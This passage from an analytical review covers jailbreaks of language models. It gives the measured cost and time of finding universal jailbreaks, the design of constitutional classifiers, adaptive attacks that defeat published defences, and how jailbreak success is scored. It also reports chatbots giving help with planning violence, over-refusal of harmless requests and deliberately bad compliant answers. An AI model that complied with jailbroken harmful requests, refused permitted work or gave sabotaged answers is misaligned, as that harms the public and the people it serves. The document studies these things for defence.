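An attacker has to spend the seven hours only once. If the resulting universal jailbreak works for 100 requests, that is about four minutes per request, and other people can use it too until the developer notices and blocks it. However, the seven hours is how long it took specialists who test models for a living. A beginner might need much longer or give up, and a commercial service might close the account first.

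The institute's 7 hours also cannot be compared with GAO's 12, because the institute timed the search for a reusable attack, whereas GAO timed the whole effort to obtain the information for one scenario.

### The price of a jailbreak on four models

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measured how much money it takes to jailbreak a model. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes a test of four leading models in several high-risk domains, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cybersecurity. The researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, built software to combine them, and ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful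 requests in a domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The last two costs are lower limits for this search method, because the search ended without finding a jailbreak. Spending $14,200 might not be enough to find one this way, and a different method might cost less. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, meaning that a model that fails it is open to attacks that other developers already defend against, but a model that passes isn't necessarily secure. The hundredfold cost gap in the announcement's title is between Grok and the two models that weren't jailbroken. The gap between Gemini and those two models is about fiftyfold.

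Cisco also found large differences in a test of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Its researchers gradually steered conversations towards biological weapons, and The Next Web reports that attack success rates ranged from 8% to 88%. They got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user. The two tests measured different things, since a conversation that draws out some forbidden information is a jailbreak, but FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on most requests in a domain.

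Some chatbots comply with harmful requests without a jailbreak, so how hard they are to jailbreak is irrelevant. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* covers a test from November and December 2025 in which researchers simulated users planning violence, apparently without disguising the requests. Across all the chatbots, about 75% of responses gave "actionable assistance" and 12% discouraged violence. Claude discouraged it in 76% of cases, while Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%. The 75% figure may include material that is harmless in itself, such as the campus maps ChatGPT offered.

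### Guards trained on written rules

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for one kind of safeguard in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content that are permitted and forbidden. A constitution might allow questions about the history of chemical weapons but forbid instructions for making them.

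A language model uses this list, called a constitution, to write many sample requests and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. The researchers have some of the samples translated or reworked in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the examples cover forms that a plain list of forbidden questions would leave out. They then train two classifiers on the samples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token. If the threat changes, the developer can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

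The output classifier can stop a harmful answer after it has begun, which helps compensate for the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues described. The translated and reworked samples help fill gaps in coverage.

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. The company offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would extract detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

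The researchers then built a more practical version of the classifiers and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate in a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get this version to answer eight questions it was meant to block. Of more than 300 participants, four succeeded on all eight, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak. The automated test had not shown how soon this would happen. But the participants spent several thousand hours in total, so the classifiers had made universal jailbreaks rare and time-consuming to find.

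Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The earlier output classifier checked the answer without the question, so an attacker could get around it by having the model phrase a forbidden answer to look harmless by itself. The new classifier checks the whole exchange, which makes such answers easier to recognise but takes more compute.

To reduce computation, the researchers run a lightweight check first and send only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. The first check includes a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from numbers the main model has already produced while processing the text. Using two stages also reduces wrongful blocks, because a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

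The combined system needs about one fortieth of the computing power required to run the large classifier on every exchange. It refused 0.05% of production traffic. Testers spent about 1,700 hours red-teaming the system, which means attacking it to find weaknesses, and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

The developer ran these tests on its own product, and the classifiers focus on weapons that can cause mass casualties, especially chemical and biological ones. That focus may be why GAO could obtain information from Claude a few months later, since GAO's scenarios involved conventional explosives and the electrical grid. This explanation can't be checked because GAO's results are anonymous. In FAR.AI's test, which did include explosives, the newer Claude Fable 5's safeguards held in every domain.

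### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A published attack success rate is usually an average over a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a guard faces 1,000 attacks, of which 999 never succeed and one succeeds on 80% of forbidden requests. The average success rate is 0.08%, which looks excellent, yet anyone who finds the working attack will succeed 80% of the time.

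Fixed tests also become less reliable once their attacks are public. Developers can then train their guards on those attacks or close copies, which lowers the measured attack success rate even if a new kind of attack would work as well as before. An adaptive attacker learns something from each refusal about what the guard recognises and changes the next attempt accordingly.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. Several of the defences were academic prototypes, and the attackers could make far more attempts than a company might allow before closing an account. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often commercial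 products fail, but it shows that the original figures were weak evidence that the defences could withstand attacks designed to defeat them.

FAR.AI's figures for Grok show a milder version of the same effect. Random combinations of techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attacks, while combinations chosen with expert guidance produced 385 in 500. The model and the set of techniques were the same in both cases.

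The zeros in that test are also limited evidence. If a randomly assembled attack had a 0.3% chance of being a universal jailbreak, there would still be about a 5% chance that 1,000 independent attacks all failed. The random search therefore makes a rate much above 0.3% unlikely for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only for attacks assembled in the same way from the same public techniques. It doesn't put an upper limit on the success rate of an expert who invents a new technique.

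Successful attacks are easier to interpret than failed ones. If an expert finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours, someone with the same skill and access needs at most seven hours to find one. A failed search shows only that the testers' method did not work within their budget. To judge a low success rate, a reader therefore needs to know who attacked the system, how long they had, whether they could change their approach after a refusal, and whether they faced the complete product, with its guards and account monitoring, or only the model.

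### The price in wrongful blocks

A low attack success rate means little without a measure of how often the safeguard blocks harmless prompts. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones and 600 that are actually toxic. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation just under 0.9 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). Most developers had thus made their models safer largely by making them more cautious in general.

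The prompts in *OR-Bench* were written to cause mistakes, so its refusal rates are higher than those in everyday use. The Bluesky test by Majumdar and colleagues used real posts, and its results can be used to estimate how much one of the two errors increases when the other is reduced. Gemma 4 moderated the same random sample twice, once with written rules and once with typical examples instead. The numbers below are for 1,000 posts, 27 of them harmful, and are calculated from the published percentages.

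| Gemma 4's instructions | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 9 | 25 |
| Typical examples | 2 | 56 |

With the examples, the model caught about seven more harmful posts and wrongly flagged about 31 more harmless ones, which is between four and five extra false flags for each additional harmful post caught. The sample contained few harmful posts, so another sample could give a noticeably different ratio. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the rule. A platform might accept it for threats of violence, but probably not for rudeness.

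Such ratios apply to a guard of a given quality. The step from Anthropic's first practical classifiers to their successor reduced wrongful blocks without an evident loss of protection. In a million harmless requests, an additional refusal rate of 0.38% means 3,800 wrongful blocks, and a rate of 0.05% means 500. (The two figures come from different traffic, so the comparison is rough.)

A refusal rate that averages 0.05% over all traffic could also be much higher for some users, such as virologists. People who ask for recipes or help with a spreadsheet rarely trigger a guard against biological weapons, so nearly all of its wrongful blocks affect people who work near the forbidden topic. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

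Developers could give such users wider access after checking who they are. The check provides information that the text of a request doesn't contain, which avoids some of the trade-off, but developers must then decide whom to trust and detect stolen or shared accounts.

### Failing safeguards or rising costs

According to FedScoop, Walsh sees GAO's results as a sign that AI companies do not fully control their own products. There is plenty of evidence for this view. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. A few months later, GAO's investigators jailbroke all four platforms they tested, each in less than 12 hours. GAO had already written in December 2025 that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. These results show that the tested systems' safeguards cannot enforce content rules exactly.

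The British government reads much the same evidence more favourably. Its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledges that every system remains vulnerable, but describes "huge strides". On this view, a safeguard is useful if it delays attackers and makes most of them give up. Increasing the delay from 10 minutes to 7 hours is then real progress, and so is the absence of a universal jailbreak on two of the four models FAR.AI tested. FAR.AI says existing engineering could prevent the vulnerabilities it found on the other two.

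The two views differ more in the kind of attacker they assume than in the facts. Having to spend seven hours will discourage someone acting on impulse, but not an organised group. Even a safeguard with no universal jailbreak may fail against a group that needs only one answer, because an attack that works on a single request is enough.

A stronger objection to the optimistic view is that attackers can choose among models. An attacker willing to use any of the four models FAR.AI tested would pay about $58, even if the cost of jailbreaking Claude rose from $14,200 to a million dollars. One developer's spending on safeguards protects the public only to the extent that its model can do something dangerous that more weakly protected models cannot. Models with published weights reduce that protection further, because people can run them without any monitoring.

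The gains are also concentrated in a few domains. Anthropic could justify writing a constitution, generating examples and paying for thousands of hours of attacks because the outputs it wanted to block might help someone kill many people. A shop that forbids its bot to discuss competitors will not do the same. Most content rules still depend on safety training, a system prompt and perhaps a general-purpose guard. The 10 minutes that Davies reports for less protected content is probably a better guide to the strength of these defenses than the 7 hours.

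## How hallucination and jailbreaks affect each other

A jailbreak can get a model to answer a forbidden question, but the answer may be false. Some of the output in GAO's covert tests contained errors, for example. If jailbroken models often hallucinate, some attacks that researchers count as successes produced nothing an attacker could use. Hallucination and vulnerability to jailbreaks may also be connected inside the model, so reducing one could increase or decrease the other.

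### False answers that count as successful attacks

To calculate an attack success rate, researchers have to decide which answers count as successes. The simplest method searches each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if there are none. Other methods use a language model or a specially trained classifier to judge whether the answer is harmful. All of these methods can count an attack as successful when the answer gives confident instructions that would not work.

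In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that many recorded jailbreaks were really hallucinations. They use the word broadly, to include answers that contain wrong facts or instructions, argue against the request, wander off the subject, or are too incoherent to use. The attacks cause some of these hallucinations, because many add irrelevant or garbled text to the prompt.

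The researchers built a stricter scorer, BabyBLUE. It first checks whether an answer is harmful at all, then whether it is coherent and relevant. Depending on the topic, it may also run code in an isolated environment or compare factual claims with experts' reference answers. To test it, human experts judged 200 answers and found 90 real successes. The table compares their judgments with the results from BabyBLUE and from the scoring methods of two older benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench.

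| Scoring method | Answers counted as successes | Confirmed by the experts | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases (AdvBench) | 95 | 40 | 50 |
| Trained classifier (HarmBench) | 110 | 70 | 20 |
| BabyBLUE | 79 | 68 | 22 |

The refusal-phrase method counted 95 successes, close to the experts' 90, but it misjudged 105 of the 200 answers. The totals were close because its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. A scorer can therefore produce a plausible overall attack success rate while classifying individual answers no more accurately than chance.

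Mei and colleagues also wrote requests for which false answers are especially hard to detect, and the scores fell much further on these. One attack on a small Llama 2 model had a success rate of 51% when measured by checking for refusal phrases, 28% by HarmBench's classifier and 9% by BabyBLUE.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if the model understood the request and answered it completely. They ran 11 attacks on GPT-4o mini, discarded answers that contained refusal phrases, and labelled 330 others by hand. Their published percentages imply that 73 of the 330 answers, or 22%, were successes. The scoring method from JailbreakRadar, another benchmark, counted 305 of the 330 as successes. A method that relied on Llama Guard counted none as successes, yet it classified 78% of the answers correctly because most of the attacks had failed.

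JailMeter removes irrelevant text from an answer before judging what is left, and it agreed with the human labels 97.3% of the time. The same researchers chose the criterion and built the scorer, so this figure shows how consistently JailMeter applies the criterion, not whether the criterion is right. When they rescored the 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models, some attacks did much worse than in their original papers. An attack that repeatedly rewords a request can change its meaning, and the model then answers a different question without refusing.

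JailMeter does not check whether a complete answer is true. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) puts incorrect answers in a separate category from refused, irrelevant, unhelpful and successful ones. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) divides an answer into steps and checks each one. This method lowered the false-positive rate by 14.9 percentage points on a test set about strategic dishonesty, in which a model seems to comply but deliberately gives a bad answer. Such an answer is closer to a lie than to a hallucination, but a scorer that does not check for truth counts both as successes.

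Whether the strictest scorer is the right one depends on the content rule. If a rule forbids a model to explain how to make a certain weapon, a false explanation may still be a violation that the scorer misses. Instructions that cannot work may not break a rule that forbids only real help. Wrong instructions can still endanger the person who follows them, and an expert may be able to correct a mistake that a beginner would miss.

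### How much ability a jailbroken model loses

Researchers call the drop in a model's performance under a jailbreak the "jailbreak tax". Nikolić and colleagues measured it in 2025 for eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack. A large drop would give the public some protection even after a safeguard fails.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this protection lasts as models improve. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, using five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences in place of forbidden ones. These questions have known answers, so the researchers could compare each model's score with and without each jailbreak. They tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score for each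 jailbreak on each question set, as an attacker would.

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost an average of 33.1% of its score, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost an average of 7.7%, or 7.1 points. Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

Much of the difference comes from whether the model reads the question correctly. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the text in code, which weaker models often misread. In the transcripts the researchers examined, models that decoded the question correctly also tended to answer it correctly (a correlation of 0.79). Wei and colleagues had seen the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt also tended to reduce accuracy more.

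Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that require reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore still perform much worse on a long project, even if it can provide a single fact with little loss in accuracy.

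Anthropic's current classifiers block most of the 28 jailbreaks, so an attacker would seldom see the accurate answers. However, one automated attack got 92% to 100% of exchanges past the classifiers on 25 forbidden biology prompts, depending on the model. It lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy score by only about 2%. This is a much worse result for the classifiers than the one Cunningham and colleagues reported, since their testers found no universal jailbreak. The attack finds its wording by automated trial and error, so account monitoring might interrupt the search, but this test measured only the classifiers.

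Hallucination therefore seems to give less protection as models improve. The low share of real successes in Huang and colleagues' labelled set came from GPT-4o mini, a small model released in 2024. Stricter scoring would probably disqualify fewer of a stronger model's answers. The same researchers found that small models sometimes resisted an attack only because they could not follow its instructions. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on a loss of ability to argue that a model is safe.

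That recommendation is based on tests of one company's models with harmless questions. Multiple-choice tests also cannot detect details that a model invents in a long answer. The jailbreak tax covers only the errors that a jailbreak adds, not the hallucinations that occur without one.

### Do the two failures share a cause?

In *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that hallucinations and jailbreaks arise from the same weakness. Their argument relies on attention, the mechanism that weights each input token by how much it should influence the next token. The weights add up to one.

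In their account, an attacker picks a forbidden answer y* and changes the input x to make that answer more probable. The attacker's "loss", the quantity to be made as small as possible, is

−log p(y* | x)

which approaches zero as the probability of the forbidden answer approaches one. They describe a hallucination as attention that has gone to the wrong place. If A_t is the weight on a chosen target token and A_j the weight on any other token, the hallucination loss for each output token is

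−log A_t + λ × (the sum of log A_j over all the other tokens)

Making this smaller moves attention towards the target and away from everything else. The number λ sets how much the second part counts.

The researchers then state two propositions. The first is that the two losses converge to the same value as the model concentrates its attention on the target token and its output on the target answer, provided that λ shrinks towards zero. The second is about the losses' gradients, which show how to change the input slightly to alter each loss fastest. If λ is large enough, the main parts of the two gradients point the same way, so a change that promotes one failure should also promote the other.

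The mathematics only weakly supports a shared cause for hallucination and jailbreaks. Each loss measures how far the model is from putting all its weight on a target, so their agreement in the limit is largely built into the assumptions. The propositions also require opposite values of λ, close to zero for one and large for the other.

Jin and colleagues tested the propositions on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two small open models that accept both images and text, using 50 common-sense questions with image input turned off. Over 80 rounds of adjustment, both losses fell and the gradients' similarity stayed above 0.93, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But they produced the "hallucinations" by forcing attention onto a fixed position, which does not necessarily make a model state something false. The theory also does not cover facts missing from the training text, because shifting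 attention cannot supply them.

Their tests of practical remedies are more persuasive. OPERA and VCD reduce hallucination by changing how the model distributes its attention. Goal Prioritization and AdaShield-Static defend against jailbreaks with instructions added to the prompt. The researchers tried all four on both problems. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, with the attack success rate for one of the two attacks they used.

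| Remedy | Intended to reduce | Correct answers on HallusionBench | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.6% | 82.2% |
| OPERA | Hallucination | 42.8% | 34.8% |
| VCD | Hallucination | 35.6% | 30.6% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 30.2% | 27.8% |

Every remedy helped with both problems, and the two hallucination remedies stopped more attacks than Goal Prioritization did. MiniGPT-4 showed much the same pattern.

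The same remedy can reduce both hallucination and successful jailbreaks even if they have no common cause. For example, telling a model to examine its input carefully might help it describe a picture accurately and also notice a forbidden request. Making the model more reluctant to answer would also lower the attack success rate, and the main results do not show how many harmless requests the models refused afterwards.

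### Can making a model more truthful weaken its refusals?

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found the opposite relationship. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small text model, and first tested two existing methods that make a model more truthful by altering its internal activity as it writes. Both methods improved its answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, but also made it answer more of the harmful requests in AdvBench and StrongREJECT.

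To study the effect more closely, the researchers trained a small add-on to the model on wrong answers. This gave them a direction in the model's internal activity that led towards falsehood. They then shifted the activity in the opposite direction by increasing amounts.

| Strength of the push towards truth | Correct on TruthfulQA | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
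| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A weak intervention had little effect on either truthfulness or refusals. At strength 3, the model answered about six more questions per hundred correctly, but its refusals had begun to collapse. The harmful requests appear to have been made without a jailbreak, so these "attack success rates" mostly measure how often an altered model complies with plain requests. The effect is closer to training the refusals out of a model than to finding an input that gets around them.

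Mahmoud and colleagues explain the trade-off through attention heads, small units in a model that each distribute attention differently. They switched off one head at a time and measured how the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer changed. If the wrong answer lost more probability than the right one, the head had been supporting the wrong answer. They used the same method on pairs of refusals and harmful answers to find the heads that support refusals.

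Some heads did both jobs. Pushing the model towards truth weakened these shared heads, and when the researchers disabled the 20 most important ones, the model complied with many more harmful requests. This supports their explanation but does not prove it. The researchers had selected those heads partly for their role in refusals, so disabling them was likely to weaken refusals whatever else the heads did. They had also identified the refusal heads using 157 requests that the model had stopped refusing after the push towards truth, which makes an overlap easier to find.

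Strong pushes may damage the model. Comparing them with equally strong pushes in random directions would help show whether truthfulness itself was responsible. For larger models, the researchers report that three sizes of Llama 2 answered between 9% and 26% of the AdvBench requests after one of the truthfulness methods. They give no rates for the unaltered models, so those figures don't show how much the method changed the answer rate.

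### The proposed repair

Further training can also weaken refusals, even when the training data are harmless. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained Llama 3 on common-sense questions, the attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 9.2%. They attribute the increase to the same shared heads and propose a way to protect refusals during training.

They first use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. This lets them separate features linked to refusal from features linked to hallucination, even within one head. At each training step, they then remove the part of the weight change that would affect the refusal features. If refusal were the north–south axis on a map, a step to the north-east would become a step due east. The formula is

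g⊥ = g − Π(g)

where g is the gradient that sets the weight change and Π(g) is the part of it that lies along the refusal features.

With this repair, the trained model's attack success rate was 0.6% on AdvBench and zero on StrongREJECT. Its average score on seven language tasks was 75.1%, compared with 76.4% for LoRA, a common training method that adjusts a small number of added weights. In a harder test, a tenth of the training examples were harmful. The LoRA model then answered 55.2% of the AdvBench requests, while the repaired model answered 4.0%.

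The repair does not clearly remove the trade-off that motivated it. Refusals fell most steeply when the model was pushed strongly towards truth, but the researchers tested the repair on ordinary further training instead. On one of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice measures, the repaired model's score rose only from 34.8 to 36.5. The researchers also acknowledge that having to train a sparse autoencoder may make the method impractical for large models.

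### Whether the results conflict

Jin and colleagues found that methods for reducing hallucination made models harder to jailbreak, while Mahmoud and colleagues found that such methods made a model more likely to answer harmful requests. These findings cannot both hold for reducing hallucination in general, but the experiments differed in several ways.

| | Jin and colleagues | Mahmoud and colleagues |
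|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which accept images | Mainly Llama-3-8B, text only |
| Hallucination remedy | Redirects attention across the input | Pushes internal activity towards truthful answers |
| Test of truthfulness | Questions about images | Questions that invite common falsehoods |
| Harmful requests | Two jailbreaks aimed at image models | Apparently plain requests |
| Attack success before the remedy | 75–86% | Below 1% |

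The models' starting points alone could explain much of the disagreement. Most attacks succeeded against LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, so almost any change to the models might have lowered the attack success rate. Llama 3 refused nearly everything, so its rate had little room to fall. The methods for reducing hallucination also worked differently. One that makes a model rely more on a picture may help it recognise a forbidden request in the picture, while one that discourages common falsehoods may also make the model less likely to refuse.

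The two results are compatible if hallucination and refusal depend on some of the same components. Changing a shared component can improve both behaviours, or improve one and worsen the other. Neither experiment shows which outcome is more likely in a current product. Developers now reduce hallucination largely by adding search and training models to abstain, and neither team tested those methods.

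An experiment to settle this question could use several current open-weight models. Researchers would apply search, abstention training and an internal push towards truth to each model, at several strengths. The controls would be random pushes of equal size and the same amount of training on unrelated material. Researchers would measure wrong answers, abstentions, general ability and compliance with plain forbidden requests. They would also test each version against attackers who adapt their jailbreaks to it, and use a separate set of harmless requests to check what it wrongly blocks.

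If Mahmoud and colleagues are right, a model should comply with more forbidden requests as it becomes more truthful, and the increase should be larger than in the controls. If Jin and colleagues are right, jailbreaks should become rarer without an increase in wrongful blocks. The outcome could also differ between remedies, and developers would then have to retest a model's refusals after each change meant to make it more truthful.

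The researchers would also need to check whether the forbidden answers were accurate. If a remedy for hallucination left the number of successful jailbreaks at 100 but raised the share of accurate answers from 40% to 80%, the count of refusals would stay the same, but an attacker would get 80 accurate answers instead of 40.

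## Which content rules a guard could enforce exactly

Guards have become more accurate, and Anthropic's newer classifiers wrongly block far fewer requests than its earlier ones did. A guard could enforce some content rules without ever blocking allowed content or missing forbidden content, but a mathematical proof shows that this is impossible for others.

In the preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (5 November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long work out which rules belong to each group. They apply theorems from the 1930s and 1950s to language models, and they acknowledge that several of their results are close to known ones. In 2006, for example, Hamlen and colleagues proved a similar result about software that checks other programs before they run.

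### Questions that no algorithm can settle

A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, even when the algorithm can take any finite amount of time. Faster computers therefore can't make undecidable questions decidable.

The halting problem is Turing's question of whether a program will eventually stop. To see why it is undecidable, suppose a program called Predictor always gave the correct answer. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, that runs Predictor on Contrary itself and does the opposite of what Predictor outputs. If Predictor outputs "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if Predictor outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. Predictor is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

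People can still answer the question for many individual programs, often just by reading them. The proof only rules out a single method that works for all programs.

### When an exact guard exists

Amer and colleagues treat a content rule as a fixed set of forbidden texts. Their guard is an algorithm, possibly a language model, that examines the prompt and the output and always reaches a verdict. They also assume that the model can produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices during sampling. Under these assumptions, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the rule forbids it.

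If an algorithm can decide whether the rule forbids any given text, it can serve as the guard. To prove the converse, suppose an exact guard exists and someone wants to know whether the rule forbids a certain text. They can try every combination of prompt and random choices in turn until the model produces that text. The search must end, because the model can produce any text. They then submit the prompt and the text to the guard, which gives the right verdict. The search and the guard together are an algorithm that decides the rule.

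If a rule is undecidable, every guard for it makes infinitely many errors, because a lookup table could correct any finite number of them and the rule would then be decidable. A guard that misses no violations must therefore wrongly block infinitely many permitted texts. Letting the guard decide partly at random doesn't help, because it will still get some text wrong at least half the time.

### From banned words to harmful programs

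A guard can exactly enforce a ban on any list of phrases, such as OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex. Rules of form can also depend on some context. For instance, a guard can exactly enforce a ban on a word except when a certain other word immediately follows it.

No algorithm can decide a rule that forbids every false statement about whole numbers and permits every true one, if the statements may use addition, multiplication and phrases such as "for every number". Amer and colleagues show this using Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. It also follows from the halting problem, because for any program there is a statement of arithmetic that is true exactly when the program stops. A guard that could recognise every true statement could therefore determine whether any program stops, which no algorithm can do. If the statements may use addition but not multiplication, an algorithm can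 decide them all.

This result has little bearing on most of the false statements that chatbots make. Whether a court convicted someone of fraud is not a question of arithmetic, and a guard with access to the court's records can look it up. Rules against defamation or false polling dates are hard to enforce mainly because the guard lacks information or misreads it.

Rules about what a program does are undecidable, and the reason applies directly to models that write code. A rule might forbid programs that delete a user's files. Any program can be turned into a new one that runs the original without letting it touch the files, then deletes them if the original stops. The new program deletes the files exactly when the original stops, so an exact guard for this rule would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this argument to other behaviour. In Amer and colleagues' adaptation,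 it covers every rule that judges programs only by their actions and forbids some programs but not all.

A time limit makes such a rule decidable. If the rule forbids only programs that delete files within their first million steps, a guard can run each program for a million steps in an isolated environment and check whether it deletes any files.

Amer and colleagues also consider rules about a message's effect on its reader. They imagine a reader with unlimited time and memory who follows any instructions exactly. A message to this reader can contain a program, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether the message leads to a harmful act. Real people misunderstand instructions, lose interest and refuse, so the researchers say this result is not a theorem about persuasion. It does not settle whether a guard could enforce a rule about effects on real people.

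### What the proof leaves possible

The strongest practical objection is that real models stop at a length limit. They therefore have only finitely many possible outputs, and a table could in principle list the right verdict for each. An exact guard then exists for every rule of this kind, including those that are undecidable when text length is unlimited. Amer and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that, for an undecidable rule, no single algorithm can construct the exact guard for every length limit. They concede that this does not show that the guard for a particular limit would be unavailable or require a lot of computation.

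Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power of 5,000 possible outputs of 1,000 tokens. A practical guard would need a shorter method, and the theorem does not determine whether one exists for a particular product. It does refute any company's claim to have a general method that enforces every rule perfectly.

The proof also doesn't account for how often errors occur. A guard could be wrong about infinitely many texts without anyone ever seeing a mistake, if all those texts were longer than any book. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any rule and any fixed pattern of use, some guard misses no violations and makes as few wrongful blocks as desired.

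To see why, take a finite list of outputs that together account for more than 99.9% of what the model produces. The guard passes the permitted outputs on the list and blocks everything else, so wrongful blocks make up less than 0.1% of all outputs. But someone has to know which outputs on the list are permitted, and for an undecidable rule no algorithm can sort every possible list. For a general chatbot the list would also be too long to compile, but a shop whose bot answers 50 standard questions could use this method.

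In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) adapts Gödel's reasoning to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST, where he works, announced the result as proof that there will always be a prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules. That claim is too broad if it includes rules about form, such as a ban on listed words, because no prompt can get a listed word past a guard that detects it whenever it appears in an output. NIST also notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find these prompts. Vassilev recommends constant testing and updating, so that finding a new attack takes more resources than attackers have.

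### The cost of rare successes

A guard that is nearly always right can still allow great harm if attackers seek out its mistakes. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss each time someone uses a system:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the least harm such an output does.

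Suppose one use in 100,000 is an attack, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success does at least $5 million of harm. The expected loss is at least 0.00001 × 0.02 × $5,000,000, or $1 per use. At a million uses a day, that is at least $1 million a day. This loss comes from only two successful attacks in every 10 million uses, so more than 99.9999% of the guard's decisions could still be correct.

Reducing any of the three factors reduces the bound in proportion. If the guard improved so that only 0.2% of attacks succeeded, the bound would fall to 10 cents per use. If the forbidden output were an unwanted joke that did $5 of harm, the bound with the original guard would be a ten-thousandth of a cent.

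The actual loss may be higher, because ordinary users may also receive forbidden outputs. The formula assumes that no use has a negative loss, so it doesn't subtract the system's benefits. The formula also applies to decidable rules whenever the guard in use is imperfect.

The bound is only as accurate as its inputs, and nobody has reliable figures for all of them. The harm is especially hard to estimate because it depends on what the attacker could have done without a chatbot, an objection Anthropic raised to GAO's tests. Amer and colleagues assume the three quantities rather than measure them. The formula is still useful for checking a safety claim because it shows that neither a guard's accuracy on ordinary traffic nor its attack success rate is enough to estimate the loss.

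### Stopping actions instead of judging text

Exact enforcement is sometimes possible elsewhere in the system, where an AI agent runs programs and uses tools. A developer can install a monitor there that checks each action and stops the program before a forbidden action takes effect.

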